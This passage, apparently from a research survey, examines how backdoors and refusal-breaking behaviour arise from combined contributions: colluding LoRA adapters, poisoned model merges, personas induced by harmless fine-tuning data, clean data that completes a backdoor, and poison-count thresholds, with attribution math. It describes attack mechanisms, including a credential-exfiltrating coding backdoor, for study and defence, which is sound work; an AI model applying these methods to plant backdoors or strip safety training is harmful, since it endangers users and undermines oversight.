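Two other studies applied the idea to the safety training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes a mathematics adapter and a writing-style adapter. Training explicitly rewarded each adapter for refusing when loaded alone, and each on its own left the model's refusals close to normal. With both loaded, Llama 3 complied with up to 98.2% of the harmful requests in one standard test set, and Qwen2.5 with 91.1% or 100%, depending on which program judged the answers.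 Success was lower on a second, harder set. The plain-language requests contained no trigger phrase, so the combination of adapters was again the trigger.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, got a similar result by altering whole models, with an attack called TrojanMerge. Their merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unaltered models. The researchers describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals when used alone, but the rate of harmful answers rose by more than 20 percentage points in three of the six, in one case from 3.1% to 26.3%. All six also lost between 5 and 16 points on a general knowledge test. Anyone who compared the three less safe models with their originals would have had grounds for suspicion, so TrojanMerge is weaker evidence than *LoRango*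 or MergeBackdoor that the parts can look clean.

Merging can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so the three merges of unaltered models are a useful control. They gave harmful answers about as often as the models that went into them. A jump to over 70% would therefore be hard to explain as an accidental effect of merging, at least for models like these.

### One designer behind several uploads

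In each of these four attacks, one designer made all the parts that had to fit together, so there is a single culprit even if the parts appear on a download site under different names.

The leave-one-source-out test works quite well here. On SDXL, removing the Signature adapter lowers the success rate from 98.7% to 3.4%, a score of 95.3 points, and removing the Payload adapter lowers it to 2.8%, a score of 95.9 points. The same person uploaded both adapters, so an investigator who accused the uploader of each one would be right.

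However, the investigator couldn't learn that from the models, because the success rates would be the same if two conspirators had made one adapter each, or if the designer had persuaded an innocent friend to upload the second one. The close fit between a Signature and its Payload is better evidence. Mismatched pairs almost never work, so two strangers would be very unlikely to produce a matched pair by chance. This suggests that whoever made one of the adapters had access to the other or to its design, though the investigator would still need records to link that to a person.

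A contributor can also supply a necessary part of a backdoor without taking part in the attack. Chen and colleagues built a backdoor in which the attacker alters one language model and has no control over the models it is merged with. Alone, the altered model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Once it is merged with one or two ordinary models made from the same starting model, the merged model answers between 86% and 96% of harmful requests that contain the trigger.

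In their geometric explanation, the attacker places the model's weights just inside the edge of the region where the model still refuses. Any merge moves the weights a little, and the attacker trains the model so that a wide range of such moves will carry them over the edge. The benign models merged with it do not have to contain anything unusual.

The table compares one of these merges with a *LoRango* pair. The second part in Chen and colleagues' merge is an ordinary coding model.

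| Experiment | First part alone | Second part alone | Both | Who made the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRango*, SDXL | 2.8% | 3.4% | 98.7% | one designer made both |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | an attacker made the first, an innocent developer the second |

Both rows show the "both needed" pattern, and the numbers don't distinguish the guilty pair from the pair with an innocent member. In the second pair, the leave-one-source-out test even gives the innocent coding model a higher score than the attacker's model. If the remaining model is used as published, removing the attacker's model lowers the rate by 87.5 points, while removing the innocent model lowers it by 92.5. This happens because the innocent model occasionally answers a harmful request, while the attacker trained the altered model to refuse them all.

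When Chen and colleagues added an innocent multilingual model to the merge, the attack's success rate was 94.2%. Removing that model lowers the rate by less than 2 points, while removing the attacker's model lowers it by about 88. They did not report a merge without the coding model, but the attack is meant to work with any partner from the same family, so the coding model would probably be replaceable too.

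This suggests a better way to test a merge of two parts: swap each part for an unrelated one of the same kind instead of just removing it. If the backdoor survives every change of partner, the part that stayed is the likely source. This test would clear the coding model in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It could not single out one member of a *LoRango* pair, because swapping either one ends the attack, but that result would show that the backdoor depends on the specific pair.

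### The uploader who didn't know and the user who chose the merge

An account that supplied a bad part may belong to someone who only passed it on. People often publish the models they merge, and others then merge those models again. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged descendants of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *LoRATK* shows how an attacker could exploit this habit. It trains one backdoored adapter and merges it, with no further training, into many useful adapters that other people have shared. The merged adapters keep both their usefulness and the backdoor. Someone who downloads one because it works well, combines it with something else and uploads the result spreads the backdoor without knowing it.

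Whether that person was careless depends partly on what a check could have found. In *LoRATK*, the adapter already contains the backdoor, so a thorough test might reveal it if the uploader came across the trigger. But if someone passes on half of a matched pair, the attack barely exists in that half, and the detectors that missed MergeBackdoor's upstream models would be little help. It's hard to call that person negligent for missing a behaviour that their file doesn't produce on its own.

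The user who merges the parts also helps cause the backdoor, because it wouldn't exist without the merge and the user chooses how much weight each part gets. In the TrojanMerge experiments, the altered Llama 3 models, once merged, gave harmful answers to 20% of requests when the user added their changes at 0.4 of full strength, and to about 81% at full strength. For Mistral, the rate fell from about 85% to 46.9% when one of the two models received nine tenths of the weight. A leave-one-source-out test doesn't measure the user's role, because it varies only the contributors and keeps the merging method fixed.

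It is less obvious who is to blame, because adapters are meant to be combined and the designer may have influenced which ones users chose. *Colluding LoRA* points out that an attacker could present the adapters as a matching set or recommend using them together in their documentation. Doing so would shift blame back towards the designer and give an investigator a link between the two uploads that no test of the weights could provide.

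Still, the user is often the first person to have the complete combination. A site that hosts thousands of adapters cannot test every combination in advance, but a user has only one to test, and testing it can work. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that scores how suspicious each incoming request is. On the attacker's model alone, it scored a request with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 50% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the merged models, it did so 94% to 100% of the time.

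It is most reasonable to expect such a test from an organisation that merges models and offers the result to other people. A hobbyist who loads two image adapters has less reason to run a detector, and would soon notice a *LoRango* pair anyway because it alters nearly every picture. Ordinary use would not reveal a backdoor like MergeBackdoor's, because the merged model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger.

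## Can harmless data from several parties add up to a backdoor?

Harmless data from several parties can probably add up to a backdoor, but the evidence comes from experiments in which one team wrote all the data. These experiments use plain, readable training examples instead of the specially designed model parts described in the last section. An inspector could read every example and find nothing objectionable.

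### Ninety facts about one man

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported several experiments on fine-tuning, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. For one experiment, they wrote 90 questions and answers about personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography. One question asks about favourite music, and the answer is Wagner. Each answer is harmless, and none identifies Hitler on its own. After being fine-tuned on all 90, the model answered as if it were Hitler and gave harmful answers on subjects the data didn't cover.

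This is not yet a backdoor, because the persona appears without any trigger and an owner would soon notice it. The researchers therefore gave the 90 examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary instruction-following examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model trained on this mix took on the persona when a prompt used the format and behaved normally otherwise.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point in *Homeopathic Learning* to a control in which Betley and colleagues left out the roughly 3,000 ordinary examples in the mixture. The same 90 facts then produced the persona even without the trigger, so the ordinary examples had turned an obvious fault into a hidden one. If a second contributor had supplied those examples, that contributor would have helped hide the backdoor just by sending good data.

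### Triggers that nobody supplied

The format at least appears in the training data, where an investigator could look for it. Betley and colleagues also built what they call inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour is in the data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the robot in the first film, which takes place in that year. No training example mentioned 1984. The model presumably made the connection from what it had learned about the films before fine-tuning, so people who wrote ordinary web pages about *The Terminator* also contributed knowledge that the backdoor depends on.

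In a second experiment, each trigger was a string of digits with a US president's number in a fixed position. In 57201609, for example, the fifth and sixth digits give 16, for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers trained the model to act like certain presidents when given their strings, then tested it on strings for presidents they had left out. The model learned the rule in some training runs but not others, depending on the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose from chance to perfect during the second pass over the data, with no matching jump in how well the model fitted the training examples.

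Suppose several contributors had each supplied examples for a few presidents, and the finished model responded to Lincoln's string although nobody had supplied examples for Lincoln. Searching the contributions for the trigger would find nothing. The leave-one-source-out test would also need many runs, because the same data only sometimes produces the backdoor.

### Data that an honest contributor might send

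Other data with broad effects looks much more like something an honest contributor might supply than 90 facts about Hitler, which nobody would collect by accident. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned either right or left. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts about subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. On the paper's political scale, where 0 is right and 1 is left, the model trained on right-leaning answers scored 0.31 and the other scored 0.80, compared with about 0.54 before fine-tuning. One model responded to even very benign prompts with extreme views 28% of the time. Datasets about music, workplace policy and practical finance also shifted the models' politics.

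Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete names for American birds from the nineteenth century. The model then behaved as if it were still that century. It said there were 38 US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A library that had digitised old field guides could supply such names in good faith.

These models have no trigger either, but they matter here because a supplier could hardly have foreseen the result. Betley and colleagues offer no general theory of which datasets will have such effects, and they think one may be hard to find. However, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that a persona's strength on the subject of the training data predicts its strength elsewhere, and that roughly the same relationship holds for Qwen and Llama models. This could help a builder who has already noticed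 the persona, but a supplier would still need to know which persona to look for. The spread of unsafe behaviour also depended on which layers the researchers fine-tuned, a choice made by whoever runs the training.

### Dividing the facts among three parties

In each of these experiments, a single team supplied the whole dataset. Whether the effect would survive a split among several contributors is an extrapolation, though Betley and colleagues' explanation of their results gives some reason to expect it. They suggest that fine-tuning works a little like weighing evidence. A set of answers may be much more probable if the speaker is a particular character than if the speaker is an ordinary assistant, and training moves the model towards the character that makes the answers probable. In the language of odds,

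odds after training = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉₀

where each r is how many times more probable one answer is from the character than from the assistant.

As an invented example, suppose each fact is only 1.5 times more probable from Hitler, the starting odds are one in a trillion, and three contributors supply 30 facts each.

| Contributors included | Facts | Odds in favour of the persona |
|---|---|---|
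| any one | 30 | about 1 to 5 million |
| any two | 60 | about 1 to 27 |
| all three | 90 | about 7,000 to 1 |

With these numbers, the persona appears only with all three contributions, and an auditor who trained a model on any one of them would see nothing unusual. But if each fact were 3 times more probable, any two contributions would be more than enough, and removing one would change nothing. The real values are unknown, and fine-tuning resembles this calculation only loosely. Training one model on 30 of the facts and another on 60 would take little compute and show which pattern holds.

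### Clean data that completes a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues come closest to testing separate contributions. They trained models on a poisoned dataset, on a clean one, and on the two combined. One team made both datasets, but they could easily have come from different parties.

In the main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its replies, all of which contained only numbers. They also collected up to 100,000 number lists that the model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only those 5,000 replies never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered ordinary questions in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

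The numbers can carry a language through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there. This requires both models to share the same starting weights. The need for clean data extends beyond this effect. In a version with bird names, Clarke and colleagues took the answers from a book. They used 600 poisoned examples in which Michael asked for a bird and received an archaic name. On their own, these examples led Qwen3-8B to give nineteenth-century answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice received a modern name, raised the rate to 71.9%.

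Extra training does not explain the German result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, the model still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it produced German at most 4.0% of the time. Removing the users' names from all the prompts brought the rate down to zero.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and either could account for the German. Training favours small changes to the model, and in this account it takes a smaller change to attach German to the task than to the name. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve the number task, so the model answers it in English. The clean examples contain the task without any sign of German. They rule the task out and leave the name as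 the explanation. The fraction of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name.

The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 0.03. The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but it doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

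The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. A consortium easily meets this condition because its members are supposed to send the same kind of material. If hospital A's scans carry a faint mark and the other hospitals send ordinary scans in the same format, those ordinary scans provide the contrast that trains a model to detect the mark.

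An auditor who trained a test model on A's data alone could therefore miss the backdoor, though not always. Clarke and colleagues also added a white patch to handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". Without any clean versions of those digits in the training data, the patch worked almost every time on test digits from 0 to 4. It worked on only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had never poisoned, but adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that to 60.5%. The clean data widened a backdoor that an auditor would have found by testing the poisoned data alone. The language experiments used only two small models, and the German effect vanished when the researchers switched to a simpler training algorithm.

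### Behaviour that wakes during someone else's training

An attacker can also publish a model that behaves well until a user fine-tunes it on clean data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Watch Your Steps*. At each step of the attack, their program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on a general dataset, and measures how far the copy is from the behaviour the attacker wants. It then adjusts the original so that future copies come closer to that behaviour while the original stays well behaved. The program also trains the model to misbehave when random noise is added to its weights, which prepares it for kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker can't predict.

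An altered Phi-2 model, meant to insert the word "McDonald" into its answers, did so in 0.3% of them before fine-tuning. After Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned it as a user might, the rate was 47.2% with a programming dataset, 65.3% with mathematics and 43.8% with medical questions. The same datasets had no such effect on an unaltered model. In another test, altered Llama models stopped refusing requests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was the only trigger in these main tests. The researchers also made a version that inserts the advertisement only when the prompt contains a keyword, which is a backdoor in the usual sense.

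The table compares three of these results. For the two models from Gloaguen and colleagues, "innocent contribution alone" means an unaltered model fine-tuned on the same mathematics data.

| Experiment | Attacker's contribution alone | Innocent contribution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, German answers to Michael | 0% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, advertising in Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
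| Gloaguen and colleagues, harmful requests to Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 24.2% | 94.7% |

In all three cases, removing the innocent contribution ends the behaviour or nearly does. The leave-one-source-out test ranks the innocent party first in both the Llama case and Chen and colleagues' merge. In the Llama case, removing the user's harmless mathematics problems lowers the rate by 91.6 points. Replacing the attacker's model with an unaltered one lowers it by only 70.5 points, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals anyway.

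Swapping contributions works better than removing them, as it did for merged models. The altered Phi-2 misbehaved with three different datasets, which points to the model. But an investigator who tried only one replacement, the general instruction dataset AlpacaGPT4, might wrongly blame the mathematics data, because the altered Phi-2 advertised in only 0.6% of its answers with AlpacaGPT4.

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust, but their results also vary widely with the user's settings. On medical questions, 43.6% of an altered 1-billion-weight Llama model's answers contained advertising under the standard settings. The rate was 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA adapter, and less than 5% at every other learning rate they tried (the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights). They tested no model with more than 3 billion weights. They also found that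 the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps, so a user who repeats the safety tests after fine-tuning has a good chance of catching it.

### Waiting for a new label or a deletion

The idea of a backdoor that someone else completes predates today's language models. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) described such "latent" backdoors in image classifiers. At the time, many organisations downloaded a large "teacher" model, kept most of its layers and retrained the last few on their own pictures. Suppose an attacker wants future face-recognition systems to mistake anyone with a certain mark for a particular politician. Using pictures of the politician, the attacker trains the teacher to produce the same internal signals for a face with the mark as for the politician's face. The attacker then removes the politician from the teacher's possible answers and publishes the model.

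No one can test the teacher for this mistake, because it has no label for the politician. The backdoor becomes active when a customer adds the politician as a new label and trains the last layers on genuine photographs. Those layers learn to connect the model's internal signals for the politician with the politician's name, and the mark already produces those signals. Yao and colleagues built working attacks on traffic-sign, iris and face recognition. Of the four defences they tried, only retraining several layers disrupted the backdoor, and this may reduce accuracy.

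Here the leave-one-source-out test identifies the photographs of the politician as a cause of the backdoor, because removing them ends it. But it ends only because the system can no longer name the politician at all. The photographs are accurate, and the customer had good reason to include them.

Other attacks depend on a contribution that suppresses the backdoor. In camouflaged poisoning, which Di and colleagues studied, the attacker adds poisoned samples and a second set, the camouflage, that cancels their effect. The camouflage might show the trigger with correct labels. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the harm appears after the model's owner deletes the camouflage. Owners delete data through machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, often because privacy rules let people withdraw their data. *ReVeil* (2025) applies camouflaged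 poisoning to backdoors. The model passes its checks before release, and the attacker then asks the owner to delete the camouflage, as any user may. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), even the poisoned samples have correct labels.

If A supplies the poison and C the camouflage, then v(A) is 1 and v(A and C) is 0. C's leave-one-source-out score is 0 − 1 = −1, so C appears to protect the model. In the published attacks, the same attacker supplies both sets, so C is part of the attack. An honest contributor could suppress a backdoor in the same way if its ordinary records happened to contain the trigger with correct labels. If that contributor later withdrew its records for privacy reasons, the backdoor would appear immediately afterwards, and anyone relying on the deletion log would blame the wrong party. Researchers have not yet shown this happening by accident.

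### A theorem about correctly labelled data

All these cases depend on particular models and datasets, but *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proved a result that holds for any learning method. Suppose m parties supply training examples in turn and an attacker controls k of them. The attacker may change what those parties send within a limit p, which ranges from 0 (only honest data) to 1 (any examples that an honest party could have sent). At p = 0.5, for instance, the attacker might choose half of a party's examples and leave the rest unchanged.

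Let B be any bad property that the finished model either has or lacks, such as misreading one particular scan, and let μ be the probability of B without an attack. The theorem states that some attack raises this probability to at least

μ^(1 − pk/m)

apart from an error that the attacker can make as small as desired with more computation. Every example in the attack is one that an honest party might have sent. If honest data contains no wrong labels, neither does the attacker's.

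Suppose there are four hospitals and the model has a 1% chance of misreading the scan. If the attacker fully controls two of the hospitals, then p = 1, k = 2 and m = 4. The exponent is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so the probability rises from 0.01 to √0.01 = 0.1. The formula gives the same result if the attacker has half as much control over each of the four hospitals (p = 0.5, k = 4), and in that case no hospital need stand out from the rest.

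The attacker in the proof chooses among genuine examples. Before sending one, the attacker draws a candidate from honest data and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model has property B, the attacker sends the candidate. Otherwise, the attacker draws another and repeats the test. Each choice makes the final model slightly more likely to have property B, and these effects add up.

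This would take a great deal of computation in practice. With μ = 0.01, the first example alone would take about 100 simulated training runs on average. The attacker must also be able to draw samples like those of every other party. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend that assumption as the cautious one for a security proof, since an attacker could learn about the other parties' data over time.

The theorem also guarantees little for backdoors that honest training would almost never produce. If the chance of a particular backdoor is one in a trillion, controlling two of the four hospitals guarantees an attacker only a one-in-a-million chance. The result applies better to weaknesses that a model already has some chance of developing, such as an error on one unusual kind of scan. In that case, an inspector who checked every record from the two hospitals would find real patients with correct diagnoses.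 The only problem would be how the hospitals chose which records to send, and the records alone might not reveal that.

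## Why does the effect of several sources differ from the sum of their separate effects?

A source's effect on a model depends on what the model learns from the other sources, so an investigator cannot rely on measuring each contributor once and adding up the results. The effects did not add up for the matched adapters or for the clean data that completed a backdoor, where the sources supplied different kinds of material. They also do not add up when every contributor sends the same kind of poisoned sample, because a backdoor needs a certain amount of poison to take hold.

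### How much poison a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text and then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

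The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. A consortium therefore can't rely on data from its honest members to dilute the poison from dishonest ones.

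To see how this affects the leave-one-source-out test, suppose the backdoor appears at exactly 250 poisoned documents and five contributors supply equal numbers of them.

| Documents from each contributor | Total | Total without one contributor | Backdoor without one contributor? | Each contributor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 240 | no | 1 |
| 70 | 350 | 280 | yes | 0 |

If five contributors each supply 60 documents, removing any one leaves 240, fewer than the 250 the backdoor needs, so each contributor scores 1. If each supplies 70, removing one leaves 280 and the backdoor still works, so each scores 0 despite having supplied more documents. The scores add up to 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the five contributors together raise the backdoor's strength by 1 in both. Training on one contributor's data at a time doesn't recover this joint effect either, because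 no contributor supplies close to 250 documents and the separate effects add up to 0.

The scores also don't reflect how much each contributor sent. If one contributor supplies 245 documents and another supplies 5, removing either one's documents removes the backdoor, so both score 1.

The threshold depends partly on how the builder trains the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. As they raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20. If the attack worked only at or above these thresholds, two contributors with 50 poisoned examples each would both be necessary at the lowest learning rate, but either would be enough at the highest.

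### Is the threshold sharp?

Nobody knows whether there is a sharp threshold at 250 documents or anywhere else. Souly and colleagues tested no amounts between 100 and 250 in the models they trained from scratch. In a smaller model with 410 million weights, *TARE* (2026) reports partial success with 50 documents, at a rate of 60% to 79% depending on the run, by the most lenient of three measures. With 250 documents, the rate reached 100% in all three runs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that success in a poisoned adapter changed gradually. It rose unevenly between 18 and 22 poisoned examples, varied a lot between runs, and became reliable from 23. With a larger base model, 15 examples were enough.

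*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more abrupt effect. Its backdoor makes a software assistant upload the user's credentials when the date is in 2026. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly reached it from about 1,000. Near this boundary, the result depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same mix of data fitted their training examples almost equally well, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Adding poisoned examples made runs more likely to acquire the backdoor, but didn't strengthen it once acquired.

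If success does rise gradually, a contributor's effect depends on how much poison the others have already supplied. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to runs in which Llama learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−k), with k = 0.86^β

where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset. They warn that many other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve serves here only as an illustration. Suppose three contributors each supply 10 poisoned examples to a dataset of 1,000, and clean examples take the place of any that are missing.

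| Poisoned contributors | Poisoned examples | ASR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 10 | 18.6% | 18.6 points |
| two | 20 | 61.3% | 42.7 points |
| three | 30 | 79.8% | 18.5 points |

The second contributor adds more than twice as much as the first or the third, although all three send the same thing. The leave-one-source-out test measures only the effect of adding a third contributor to the other two. It therefore attributes 18.5 points to each contributor, which leaves about 24 of the total 79.8 points unexplained.

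Adding more poisoned data does not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model of training. In that model, a larger share of poisoned data strengthens the response to a faint trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one. A source that supplied poisoned data could then get a negative score, because its data weakened the response.

Too much poisoned data can also expose a backdoor. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models misbehaved that rarely. The clean data kept the backdoor hidden, as it did in the persona experiments, but v(S) would not reflect this if it measures only success on triggered inputs.

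### Adding sources and removing them

For two sources, a single number describes the departure from additivity. It is the interaction, calculated as for the matched adapters:

I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

Adding both sources raises the backdoor's strength by the sum of the effects of adding each one alone, plus I. Removing both lowers it by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, minus I. The sign changes because the effect of adding a source alone is measured without the other source, while the effect of removing it alone is measured with the other still present.

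Sources that duplicate each other have a negative interaction, which means their joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects when they are added and more than the sum when they are removed. If either of two sources is enough for a full backdoor, counted as 1, then adding each alone gives effects that total 2, but adding both gives only 1. Removing either alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 1. Complementary sources, such as two that are both needed, have a positive interaction, so their joint effect is more than the sum when they are added and less when they are removed. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) calls the redundant case submodular and the complementary case supermodular.

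A group of more than two sources can be both complementary and redundant. In the example with 70 documents each, adding each of the five sources separately has a total effect of 0, while adding them together has an effect of 1, as with complementary sources. Removing each one separately also has a total effect of 0, while removing them together has an effect of 1, as with redundant sources. Reaching 250 documents takes four contributors, so the fifth is unnecessary. Whether two contributors are complementary or redundant can therefore depend on who else is in the dataset.

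### Why influence scores add up

Measuring v for many sets of contributors requires retraining the model many times, so researchers usually estimate effects from the finished model. The classic method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine learning researchers later adopted.

The method uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits an example. In the idealised case, training settles on the weights that give the lowest average loss over all N examples. Each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and at the lowest point these pulls balance. Taking away example i upsets the balance, and the weights shift by about uᵢ/N, where

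uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so the shift is small.

Let f be the quantity the investigator cares about, such as the model's loss on triggered inputs when we count the attacker's answer as correct. A low f then means a strong backdoor. The influence function multiplies the shift in the weights by the slope of f, written ∇f:

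estimated change in f = (1/N) ∇f · uᵢ

For a group of examples, the method adds up the members' pulls, applies the same H to the total and multiplies by the same slope, so the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this results from the approximation, and that the effect of real retraining need not equal the sum of the separate effects.

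The approximation keeps H fixed, although removing a group of examples leaves the weights less constrained. It also treats f as linear, although it may not be.

On the fitted Llama curve, removing one of 30 poisoned examples lowers the success rate by about 1 point, which is that example's score. A linear estimate that adds up all 30 scores predicts a fall of about 29 points, but removing all 30 examples lowers the rate by nearly 80. In the case with five contributors and more poison than the backdoor needs, removing any single document has no effect, so all 350 scores are zero.

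### Amplification and cancellation

The error from keeping H fixed has an exact formula in linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to a set of points. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this error in terms of leverage. A point's leverage h ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the fitted line at that point depends on the point's own value. A point far from all the others has high leverage because no nearby points constrain the line there. Removing a single point changes the model's predictions by 1/(1 − h) times what the influence function estimates.

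Suppose the data contains c identical points, each with leverage h. Removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For two points with h = 0.4, this is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6, where an additive effect would give 2. When only one copy leaves, the other still holds the line near its old position. When both leave, nothing does. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

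| Leverage of each of two copies | Effect of removing both, as a multiple of removing one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 51 |

Adding up influence scores underestimates the joint effect by even more, because each score also underestimates the effect of removing one copy. If two copies each have leverage 0.4 and an influence score of 1, the scores add up to 2, but removing both copies has an effect of 10.

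Most points in a large dataset have very low leverage, because the leverages of all the points add up to the number of coefficients in the model. For such points, adding the separate effects gives nearly the right total. Poisoned samples are likely exceptions. If a yellow square appears only on c identical poisoned pictures, those pictures alone determine how a linear model responds to the square. Each picture's leverage then approaches 1/c, and the ratio in the formula grows without limit. An investigator who removed any one picture would see almost no change, even though removing all of them would eliminate the model's learned response to the square.

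Cancellation occurs when removing a group has less effect than removing only some of its members. In an example from Hu and colleagues, removing either of two points on its own raises a prediction more than removing any point outside the pair. Removing both raises it less than removing just one, because once that one is gone, removing the other lowers the prediction. An investigator who chose a pair by individual effects would therefore choose the wrong one, even if those effects were measured perfectly.

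If a backdoor behaved in the same way, a consortium might find that removing contributor B weakens the backdoor while contributor A is present but strengthens it after A has left. The proof covers only linear regression, so this is only a possibility for backdoors. Hu and colleagues suggest recalculating every score after each removal. This worked better in their experiments, including some with neural networks, but it takes more computation.

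### A correction for pairs

Heo and colleagues deal with the other error, the treatment of f as a straight line. They estimate the effect of removing a set S as

(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

where u_S is the sum of the members' uᵢ and H_f describes how f curves. The first term is the usual sum. Multiplying out the second gives a number for each pair of examples a and b:

κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b

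This number is positive for redundant pairs, in which the two examples shift the model in ways that affect f similarly, and negative for complementary pairs, in which their shifts oppose each other.

Adding the examples to the training data instead of removing them changes the sign of the first term but not the second. In an invented example, removing either of two sources raises f by 4.5, of which 4 comes from the slope and 0.5 from the curve. Adding either one then lowers f by 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The last two columns show what happens when the interaction between the sources contributes +1 or −0.5.

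| Change | Sum of separate effects on f | Redundant pair (+1) | Complementary pair (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both | +9 | +10 | +8.5 |
| Add both | −7 | −6 | −7.5 |

Because a lower f means a stronger backdoor, the signs match those for v(S). Adding both redundant sources strengthens the backdoor by less than the sum of the effects of adding each alone, and removing both weakens it by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

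Heo and colleagues show that, for classifiers, two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. So if several contributors each supply a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", those pictures are redundant. One of those pictures and an ordinary stop sign labelled "stop" are complementary, which fits the earlier finding that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor by providing contrast.

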